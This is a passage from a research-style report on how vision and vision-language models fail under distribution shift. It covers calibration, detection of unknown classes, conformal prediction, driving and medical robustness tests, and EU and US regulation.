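| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4 | 70.6 |
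| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1 | 74.5 |

In the largest Qwen3-VL model, the examples raised accuracy by 27 points on altered pictures but only 3 on ordinary ones. The two gains should have been equal if the examples had only taught the answer format. On altered pictures, accuracy rose by 16 points for the shape of signs and 19 for the colour of animals. Many of the original mistakes therefore did not happen because the model was unable to detect the property. Smaller models gained less, and for counting legs the examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary animals.

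Gavrikov and colleagues found that worked examples almost never changed which cue their models used. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding because the tasks differ. In Wang and colleagues' test, the question already names the property, and the examples show that the answer may be unusual. In Gavrikov and colleagues' test, a model has to work out from the examples which part of the picture should decide the answer. When a picture had writing across it, models could often state the rule but did not follow it.

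Small models can be almost completely insensitive to such edits. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the correct count. The model answered correctly for 138 of the 197 original pictures, and in 131 of those cases it gave the same answer after the edit.

These are errors in describing objects rather than classifying them. A model that calls a diamond-shaped stop sign an octagon has probably recognised the stop sign, which is all that an ImageNet classifier has to do. Good recognition may even contribute to the mistake, because a model that has identified the object can fall back on its usual shape. High accuracy on unusually shaped objects therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can report what is unusual about them.

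Commercial models have related difficulties. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini and several open models on pictures that contradict common sense. Most did relatively well when an object was in the wrong kind of scene, but worse when its attributes or size were unusual. The drop was larger for the open models.

### Simple visual questions for the newest models

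The broadest recent evidence on leading models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 questions cover simple tasks in language, arithmetic and vision rather than classification, and 316 of them include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve following arrows, reading charts or judging which object is in front.

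The questions come in 136 families of four similar versions. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each:

family score = Π_j [C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)]

Here c_j is the number of correct answers to version j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family, its score is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15 = 1/3, although 96% of its answers are correct.

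The five best models, all from OpenAI and Google, got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. Some drop is inevitable with such a strict measure. If mistakes occurred at random, 97% accuracy on each try would give a family score of about 61%. The actual scores are higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). About 16% of failures involved partly hidden or overlapping objects. A language model assigned these causes, but a second one attributed almost the same share to visual perception (72%).

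Extra reasoning before answering helped much less on vision tasks than on mathematical and symbolic ones. The table gives family scores in per cent for one model from each of three developers.

| Model | Mathematical and symbolic, little reasoning | Same tasks, most reasoning | Vision, little reasoning | Same tasks, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
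| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 62.4 |

The vision scores come from only 51 families, so small differences between them mean little. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 95% interval at its highest reasoning setting runs from 82% to 98%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and most of the images are generated, so the scores do not show how often models fail on everyday pictures. Individual people got 91% right on the first version of each family, less than the best models got on a single try across all versions. Nobody measured whether people would answer correctly every time across repeats and variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

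The leading models now rarely get a single simple question wrong, but they still make errors in counting and locating objects. It is less clear how well they recognise objects whose shape, texture or style has changed. No results seem to have been published for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models on cue-conflict images, ImageNet-X's visual factors, ImageNet-Sketch or LAION-C. The older tests would also be less informative now than they once were, because their images and labels have been public for years and may be in the training data. New photographs of the same objects with only the shape, markings or style changed would be a better test.

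## Do models signal when a shift has made them wrong?

A drop in accuracy does less harm if the model is less confident on the images it gets wrong, because the system can then accept answers above a confidence threshold and hand the rest to a person. For this to work well, confidence should match how often the model is right (calibration), and wrong answers should get lower confidence than right ones. A model can have one property without the other. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

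### Measuring and correcting confidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the images into bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total. The table gives an invented example with 100 images and two bins.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
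|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 40 | 60% | 20 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% or more | 60 | 95% | 54 | 90% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 points, or 0.07. This model is overconfident in both bins, but an equally underconfident one would get the same ECE.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It divides all the model's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

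p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number, T, before converting them to confidences. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 2, the confidence is 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the T that best fits the correct labels on held-out images, but a T fitted on ordinary images may be wrong for shifted ones. If a shift lowers accuracy by 30 points and average confidence by only 10, a model that was well calibrated becomes overconfident by 20 points.

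### Calibration of CLIP models

Tu and colleagues measured calibration in the same large pool of models they used to study shape and pattern. They fitted the temperature T on half of the ImageNet validation set, then tested the models on the other half and on shifted sets such as ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Before scaling, CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than other models. An earlier study had found that they were, but it was based mainly on CLIP models trained on WIT. CLIP models trained on 80 million LAION images were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models.

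The table compares CLIP models that share an architecture (ViT-B/16) but differ in training data. Accuracy and ECE summarise results across the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT | 59% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| LAION, 400 million | 61% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LAION, 2 billion | 64% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million filtered | 67% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
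| DFN, 2 billion filtered | 70% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 43% | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the calibration error of the LAION models, even though the temperature was fitted on ordinary photographs. The WIT model in the table did not improve, and the CommonPool model got slightly worse. Tu and colleagues found that scaled zero-shot CLIP models were generally better calibrated than other models on both ordinary and shifted images. On ImageNet-A, scaling reduced the calibration error of CLIP models but did not clearly help the others. Filtering the training images did not reliably improve calibration.

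Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised accuracy but increased calibration error on all the test sets. (An earlier version of the study reports that the error fell, but it also describes a trade-off between calibration and accuracy, which makes sense only if the error rose.) With WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, the error rose slightly, but temperature scaling corrected it. Contrastive fine-tuning, which had preserved shape bias, left the models overconfident even after scaling.

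### Images of unknown classes

Low confidence might also reveal that an image belongs to none of the classes a model can assign. To test this, Tu and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with images of plants, animals, scenes and other things outside ImageNet's classes. They measured CLIP's confidence by the strength of the best match between the image and a class name, and that of ImageNet classifiers by the highest softmax probability.

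A common measure of such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a random image from a known class scores higher than a random image from an unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Another measure is the share of unknown-class images the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images.

Among CLIP models with the same training source, those with higher standard accuracy were also better at detecting unknown classes. At equal accuracy, models trained on WIT detected them better than those trained on LAION on three of the test sets. Some fine-tuned models were worse at detection than their zero-shot versions, but adding ImageNet-12K to the fine-tuning helped, perhaps because its extra classes made more kinds of object familiar. The ViT-B/16 trained on 400 million LAION images had an average AUROC of 0.84, but it accepted 65% of unknown-class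 images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known-class images. A larger transformer trained on the filtered DFN images reached 0.91 but still accepted 39%.

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas cannot fully solve this problem, because such detectors do not measure whether an image belongs to a new class. Detectors based on confidence measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, while those based on features measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

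Models have low confidence on ImageNet photographs with several valid labels because more than one answer is right. Confidence-based detectors could barely tell these photographs from images of unknown classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models were as confident about pictures of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the detectors did no better than guessing at telling the two apart.

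Detectors that use a model's features can also fail. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks can classify them with little information about what separates dogs from cats, and a feature-based detector scored only 0.537 at recognising dogs as new. To find the limit for any such method, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both known and unknown classes, an advantage that a real detector would not have. On a difficult set of unknown classes, this classifier still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC, even with features from the largest model tested, a DINOv2 transformer.

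One remedy, outlier exposure, trains a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. In a ResNet-18, this improved detection on most sets of unknown classes but lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. In the earlier driving example, the network would detect more deer but recognise fewer cars in the snow. Another remedy, adding an "other" class, worked only for objects similar to that class's training examples. A network trained to label cups and skyscrapers as "other" could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters.

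Detectors are still useful, since an AUROC of 0.91 is far better than guessing. But these results mean that a detector's success on one set of unknown objects is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

### Predicting mistakes on known classes

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about classes it knows. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones under shift, and tried to improve that separation with a method called CANARY. They tested five main networks on 77 shifted test sets each, made up of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

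CANARY adds information that confidence leaves out. A ViT-B/16's final feature vector has 768 dimensions, but confidence is a single number. For any given image, a small change to the features in 767 of 768 perpendicular directions barely changes the confidence.

The method removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance suggests that the image is unusual for that class. The method then converts both confidence and distance to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images, and combines them:

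S = w · ln(s_m) + (1 − w) · ln(s_r)

Here s_m is the percentile for confidence and s_r is the percentile for closeness to the predicted class. Shin and Kim chose the weight w using only ordinary images. For ViT-B/16, w was 0.95, so its score depends mostly on confidence. The table gives AUROC for three of the networks.

| Network | Ordinary images, confidence | ImageNet-A, confidence | ImageNet-A, CANARY | ImageNet-R, confidence | ImageNet-R, CANARY |
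|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.684 | 0.687 | 0.827 | 0.829 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Plain confidence is fairly useful for detecting errors on artistic renditions and on corrupted photographs, where the ViT-B/16 averages between 0.85 and 0.86 for each of the four groups of corruptions. It is much less useful on ImageNet-A, and for the ResNet-50 it is hardly better than guessing. This is partly because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that another ResNet-50 had misclassified.

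CANARY matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 of 385 tests on the study's main measure, which compares the errors among accepted images with the fewest possible for a model of the same accuracy. This count overstates the method's benefit because it includes very small gains and most of the tests use the same photographs with different corruptions. For ViT-B/16, the average AUROC over all 77 tests rose only from 0.8537 to 0.8545. The count is more useful as evidence that CANARY almost never did worse than confidence. Several methods designed to detect unknown classes did much worse, and one had an average AUROC of 0.42 with ViT-B/16, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

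The gains from CANARY tended to be larger for models whose confidence was a poorer guide to their mistakes on ordinary images. Shin and Kim compared two ViT-B/16s that differed only in fine-tuning. The one with more reliable confidence scores gained 0.08 AUROC points on the shifted tests and almost nothing on ObjectNet, while the other gained 0.42 points on the shifted tests and 1.04 on ObjectNet. CANARY cannot detect a mistake if the image's features are typical of the class the model wrongly predicted.

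### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single answer and aims to include the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It starts with n labelled calibration images and gives each a score that is high when the model considers the correct label unlikely, for example 1 minus that label's probability. If α is the permitted rate of misses, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

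k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, k is 901. If the 901st score is 0.97, the set for a new image contains every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 3%. On average, the sets will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated. But this guarantee requires the calibration images and the new images to be interchangeable, as they are when both are drawn at random from one collection.

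A shift breaks conformal prediction's assumption that calibration and test images come from the same distribution. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) found that performance fell greatly across many conformal methods and types of network. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a ResNet-152, calibrating on 1,000 ordinary photographs and testing on corrupted versions of the other 49,000 in the validation set, repeated 200 times. With a target of 90%, coverage (the share of predicted label sets containing the correct label) was 87% under the mildest Gaussian noise and 50% under the most severe.

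Long and colleagues also tested corrections that raise the threshold according to an assumed limit on how much the shift changes the scores. One setting allowed 2% of the scores to change by any amount and the rest by at most 0.002. Under the mildest motion blur, one correction raised coverage from 87.4% to 90.7% and increased the typical set from 1.8 labels to 2.5. A stricter correction raised coverage to 96.0%, but the typical set grew to 6.8 labels. The researchers had chosen the limit to suit the mildest corruptions, and it was too small for severe ones. Someone facing an unfamiliar shift would have to guess the limit.

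A model can also have high average coverage but fail completely on particular classes. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) calibrated CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP models on half of the ImageNet validation set and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch. All three covered about 86% of the sketches, close to the 90% target. But coverage was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the classes. With 50 sketches per class, a class with true coverage of 90% would almost never fall that low by chance. In the worst class, no prediction set contained the correct label.

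Coverage was poor mainly in classes where the models were inaccurate on sketches. Results on ordinary photographs barely predicted a class's coverage on sketches, with correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19. Raising CLIP's target coverage to 99.9% lifted the worst class to 31%, with an average of 453 labels per set. A correction using unlabelled sketches restored average coverage to about 90% but left the worst class at zero. Only calibration with labelled sketches of every class helped substantially, raising the worst class's coverage to 75%.

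Handing uncertain images to a person worked better. SigLIP's sets had five labels or fewer for 74% of sketches, and its top answer was right for 77% of these, compared with 66% of all sketches. It was right for only about a third of the rest, which would go to a person, so set size did identify many of the mistakes. Using the model's confidence instead of set size would have worked about as well.

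Confidence is therefore useful for choosing which images a person should check first, but it does not make the rest safe to accept. In the SigLIP example, almost a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong. A confidence threshold chosen on ordinary images does not guarantee any particular error rate after a shift, and measuring the new rate requires labelled images from the new conditions.

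## What do the results mean where errors can cause harm?

A hospital or a carmaker needs to know how often a system will be wrong in the conditions where it will be used. ObjectNet and ImageNet-X were not designed to measure this, and their photographs mostly show everyday objects and animals. To find out whether these benchmarks predict failure in use, researchers would have to score the same models on an object benchmark and on a real task, then compare the rankings. Most studies of driving, medicine and other uses don't make this comparison, but they do test whether the benchmarks' general lessons hold in those settings.

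### Driving with several factors changed

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* tests networks that drive a car in VISTA, a simulator that builds realistic scenes from recorded drives. The study varies five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. This gives 96 combinations, though some, such as snow in summer, rarely occur.

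The main networks learned from 14 recorded drives on dry rural roads, on summer days, with other cars. The researchers then tested them in 15 other environments that differed from this one in one, two or three factors. Each run lasted 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds, and counted as a success if nothing such as a collision ended it early. The table gives average success in per cent. In the last three rows, a small transformer drives using features from a large pretrained model that the researchers left unchanged. (BLIP-2, like CLIP, learned from images and text.)

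| Driving network | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All 15 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

In the training environment, the convolutional network, the plain transformer and the BLIP-2 version all succeeded in 100% of runs, so a developer who tested only there would have had no reason to prefer one to another. Outside that environment, pretrained features raised the transformer's success by 27 to 31 points, more than the 17 points gained by replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. This fits the evidence from object benchmarks that training data matters a great deal, but the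 pretrained models also add a large network, which may account for some of the gain.

The best features may be too slow to use. The plain transformer needed about 17 milliseconds per decision and the DINO version about 40. The BLIP-2 version needed about 2,355 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres.

BLIP-2 has a serious weakness that its 88.5% average doesn't show. Its success rate was above 96% in seven of the 15 environments but only 60.6% in a city on a dry summer day, which differs from the training environment in only one factor. If the 60.6% comes from 100 independent runs, its 95% interval is about 51% to 70%.

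The effect of combined factors was not the sum of their separate effects. With BLIP-2 features, darkness alone lowered success by 7.9 percentage points and the city alone by 39.4. Adding the two losses predicts 52.7% success in a city at night, but the actual figure was 84.8%. Averaged over the study's networks, success fell by about 31% for the city, 31% for night and 29% for both together. The researchers suggest that street lighting brings out useful edges. The recorded drives may also have followed easier roads at night. Other combinations lowered success much more. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night, for example, lowered it by 81%.

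For the same reason, the number of changes is a poor measure of difficulty. All three versions with pretrained features did better with three changes than with two, but the three-change average covers only three environments. One of them is a snowy rural road with animals, where the BLIP-2 version succeeded 98.7% of the time.

The finding that training on winter drives protects best against a single change (98% success, against 65% for summer drives) has a similar problem. Only one environment listed in the study's results differs from the winter training environment in a single factor, and it has animals instead of cars. Networks that received the last 16 frames were not usefully more resilient either. The transformer among them lost only half a point with the first change, but it had already failed in 39% of runs in its training environment.

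### The same models in six kinds of work

In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with two similar models, SigLIP and ALIGN, on images from six fields. For each field, they gave GPT-4o a description and a list of possible image alterations, asked it ten times which alterations were realistic, and used those chosen in most of the answers. For example, GPT-4o picked simulated cloud for satellite images and never picked rain for medical images.

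Their main measure averages a model's error relative to CLIP's over the set C of alterations:

mCE = (1/|C|) · Σ_c (model's error rate under c) / (CLIP's error rate under c)

A value of 2 means twice as many errors as CLIP makes. Accuracy in the table is a percentage that weights each class equally.

| Task | CLIP, unaltered | SigLIP, unaltered | ALIGN, unaltered | SigLIP, relative error when altered | ALIGN, relative error when altered |
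|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road users (car, person, tram, truck) | 74 | 80 | 86 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Food photographed by hand | 86 | 53 | 65 | 2.21 | 1.92 |
| Industrial items | 80 | 71 | 80 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Kinds of medical image | 97 | 59 | 71 | 3.42 | 2.64 |
| Emotions in faces | 60 | 58 | 65 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Scenes from the air | 85 | 76 | 75 | 1.77 | 1.75 |

ALIGN recognised the most road users in unaltered pictures, with about half as many errors as CLIP, but it made slightly more errors than CLIP when the pictures were altered. The models' ranking also changed for faces. For either task, someone choosing a model by its accuracy on unaltered pictures would have picked the one that did worse on altered pictures.

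In the other tasks, CLIP's lead on altered images largely reflects its general accuracy. On medical images, SigLIP made about 14 times as many errors as CLIP before the alterations and 3.4 times as many after. The CLIP model was also larger.

The best model depended on the task, even among OpenAI's CLIP models. Of the seven versions tested, a ViT-B/32 made the fewest errors on altered driving images, 16% fewer than the reference model. But it made 51% more errors than the reference on food images and 40% more on aerial images.

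These results provide little evidence about harm, because the tasks are easier than the real work they represent. In the medical task, models distinguish a chest X-ray from a mammogram or a knee X-ray, but don't diagnose anything. In the manufacturing task, they name the item but don't look for defects, although the photographs come from a collection made for that purpose. All the alterations are also synthetic, and on object benchmarks, robustness to synthetic changes only weakly predicted robustness to newly collected photographs.

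### A tumour detector at a new hospital

Tests on real changes of site became common with *WILDS*, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. Each dataset has a shift that occurs in actual use, such as a new hospital, a new camera location or a later year. Miller and colleagues' tumour, wildlife-camera and satellite tests all come from *WILDS*.

The tumour test, Camelyon17, has tissue images from five hospitals. Developers train a model on images from three, use a fourth to choose settings and test on the fifth. If they instead split all the images at random, the training and test images would come from the same hospitals, with the same staining and scanning methods, so the test would not measure how well the model works at a new hospital.

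Error rates can rise drastically when images change. Some of the models that Miller and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on the changed images. The ordinary classifier that Li, Kumar and Pathak trained went from 48 errors per 1,000 images to 217. Their generative classifier made far fewer errors in both cases, but its errors also rose about fivefold, from 17 per 1,000 to 92.

The images are small patches of tissue, so these rates don't show how often cancer would be missed in patients. A larger weakness is that the final test covers only one new hospital. Tens of thousands of patches give a precise measure of accuracy at that hospital, but they don't show how much accuracy varies between hospitals, and it might be much higher or lower at a sixth.

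### Adjusting an error rate for a new setting

If nobody has tested a system on site, a deployer can still roughly estimate its error rate by reweighting benchmark results. The vision transformer in ImageNet-X gets 16% of all images wrong and 34% of those with an unusual texture, which make up 0.6% of the benchmark. If the model were used in a scrapyard, images with an unusual texture might make up 20% of the total.

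The error rate on the remaining benchmark images is

(0.16 − 0.006 × 0.34) / 0.994 = 0.159

and the expected error rate in the scrapyard is

0.20 × 0.34 + 0.80 × 0.159 = 0.195

So the expected error rate rises from 16% to about 19.5%, or from 1,600 to 1,950 errors in 10,000 images. Texture images would account for 35% of the errors in the scrapyard, compared with about 1% on the benchmark. A factor that barely affects the benchmark score can therefore deserve most of a developer's attention in another setting.

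The 95% interval for the 34% figure is 28% to 39%, which gives a range of about 18% to 20.5% for the scrapyard. That range covers only sampling error. The calculation also depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Texture images are as hard on site as in the benchmark | Rust and melted plastic may be harder to see through than the wool of a sheared sheep |
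| The other images are as hard as before | A new camera or poor light would raise the error on all of them |
| Texture has the same effect whatever else changes | Unusual textures may occur mostly in dark or cluttered corners |
| The classes occur in the same proportions | The site may contain mainly classes that the model confuses |
| The benchmark's labels are right | Some of the 34% may be correct answers to mislabelled photographs |
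| People identify texture images in the same way | The 0.6% counts only photographs in which texture was the main difference, whereas annotators ticked texture for 1.8% |

The second assumption is the most dangerous. ImageNet-trained networks lost 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, and no reweighting of the small differences within ImageNet would have predicted a drop of that size. In general, the method computes

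expected error = Σ_k q_k · e_k

where q_k is the share of images of kind k on site and e_k is the benchmark error rate for that kind. It corrects for a change in the shares. If a kind of image is missing from the benchmark, as a new hospital's stain is, there is no e_k to put into the formula. The estimate of 19.5% is best treated as a reason to collect images from the scrapyard, since the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower.

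All mistakes also count the same in an error rate, although confusing two kinds of scrap metal does little harm and mistaking a gas cylinder for a pipe could cause an explosion. A deployer can weight each kind of error by the harm it does before adding them up, but the benchmark doesn't provide those weights.

### Planning tests for one site

The first step is to list what varies where the model will be used, based on a few hundred images from that place. ImageNet is a poor guide to what will be common there, as Gustafson and colleagues found with unusual textures in low-income homes. The list should also include variations that object benchmarks leave out, such as the stain a hospital uses on its tissue slides or the glare on a particular road.

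Next, the deployer can test each factor alone and then in pairs. The driving results support testing pairs, since the effects of single factors did not predict the mild effect of a city at night or the severe effect of changing season and time together in some cases. Starting from one environment, the five driving factors allow eight single changes and 24 pairs, so the deployer would need 33 tests, including the starting point, instead of the 96 needed to cover every combination. Combinations of three or more changes would remain untested, and a few that seem especially dangerous may deserve their own tests.

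Each test needs enough images. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the number required is roughly

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

For an error rate near 20% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, each test needs about 246 images, or some 8,100 for all 33 tests. Fewer are enough if the same photograph can be tested before and after a change, because the comparison then depends only on the answers that change. The images also have to be independent. Two hundred frames from one video, or a thousand image patches from one patient, provide much less information than the same number of independent images.

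Measuring rare but serious errors takes far more test images. If a system makes no errors on n independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 300 images is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images without an error, in each condition that matters.

Reports on such tests should give the worst condition along with the average, because an average can hide a poor result. The clearest example is BLIP-2, which averaged 88.5% but scored 60.6% in the city. However, the worst of 33 noisy results will usually look worse than it is, and the same problem exaggerated the effect of rooms in ObjectNet. The simplest remedy is to test the worst condition again on new images and report the second result with its interval.

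Deployers have to repeat every test after fine-tuning, which can make a CLIP model better on ordinary photographs but worse on shifted ones. The driving study found weaker evidence of a similar trade-off. Adding city and night drives to the training data raised the BLIP-2 version's success rate in several environments but lowered it on snowy rural roads from 99.1% to 94.1%. With 100 runs for each figure, that drop is only about twice its standard error. The study's main example of a gain from varied training is even less certain. Adding night drives raised success in the daytime city from 60.6% to 70.1%, but the standard error of that difference is almost 7 points if the runs were independent.

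Once the system is running, the deployer needs to notice when conditions change. Confidence helps to choose images for a person to check, but it does not reveal the new error rate. Koddenbrock and colleagues propose another signal that needs no labels, the share of slightly altered copies of an image for which the model changes its answer:

FP(x) = (1/K) · Σ_k [f(c_k(x)) ≠ f(x)]

Here c_k(x) is the k-th altered copy of image x, and the bracket is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it stays the same. If two of five copies get a different answer, FP is 0.4. For the three models compared, FP was strongly negatively correlated with accuracy (−0.79 to −1.00). However, FP cannot detect a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. On road users, ALIGN changed its answers less often than CLIP but made slightly more errors.

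Measuring the error rate therefore still requires a random sample of correctly labeled images. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 400 images a rise in the error rate from 16% to 19.5% is less than twice the standard error. Changes in what the images show are much easier to spot. If unusual textures go from 0.6% to 20% of the images, a person looking at 100 images will probably notice, without knowing whether the model got any of them wrong.

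### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise in their environment. Providers must include the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

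Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no minimum score and names no test. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets robustness in the article as resilience against disruptions to performance, and aims to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. This connection matters in practice because a provider could truthfully declare 95% accuracy for a tumour detector that scores 78% at the buyer's hospital, unless the declaration also has to say where the test images came from.

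The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. For products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I), the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030.

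Special rules apply to medical devices and road vehicles, the two uses with the best evidence of failure. Medical devices fall under Section A of Annex I, so Article 15 will cover those classed as high-risk. But the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit the article's application where medical-device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where. Road vehicles fall under Section B, to which Article 15 does not apply directly. Road-vehicle laws are to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course".

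Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers who follow a harmonised standard can presume that their system complies with the matching part of the law, so companies will probably choose their tests based on the robustness standard.

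In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's driving system, FSD, performs in poor visibility. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's summary of Electrek's reporting, describes the case as of July. The investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view. It had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA also demanded records connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saved us". Tesla had removed the forward radar from two of its models in 2021 and relied on cameras instead.

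These crashes provide field evidence that no benchmark does, but they are hard to turn into a measurement. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require the distance driven in similar conditions, and the crashes alone don't show whether the system failed to detect something or detected it and reacted wrongly. ImageNet-C includes simulated fog but not sun glare or dust, so even a model with a perfect score on it would be untested in two of the three conditions.

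### Should benchmark results count towards approval?

One argument for counting benchmark results as evidence is that the tests are repeatable. Different companies can run the same test, an outsider can check the result, and a simulator can put a car on a dark road with animals without endangering anyone. Waiting for field evidence means waiting for accidents, and the evidence may then stay private. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, that Tesla redacted the reasons, and that the Dutch file is also sealed. Public tests would at least give people outside both the company and the regulator something to examine. Article 15 partly supports this view, since it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks.

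However, a benchmark can reward the wrong system. Koddenbrock and colleagues argue that general robustness tests overlook the conditions of particular uses, and their results for road users and faces show how a ranking can change. A fixed public test also gives developers a reason to train for it. The LAION-C paper asks them not to for that reason, but a company whose product depends on passing has a strong motive to ignore the request. The driving researchers say their findings still need checking on real roads. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows some of this checking by letting member states permit real-world tests of whether vehicles and other Section B products meet the Act's requirements.

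The two positions conflict less if a failed test counts for more than a passed one. A detector that loses 17 points at one new hospital has a demonstrated problem, and a regulator can reasonably ask for an explanation before approving it anywhere. Good results at that hospital would be weaker evidence, because the detector would have passed only one of the many tests that future users could set. Object benchmarks such as ImageNet-X can help identify which factors to test, but a good score on them is no evidence that a system is safe on a road or in a clinic.
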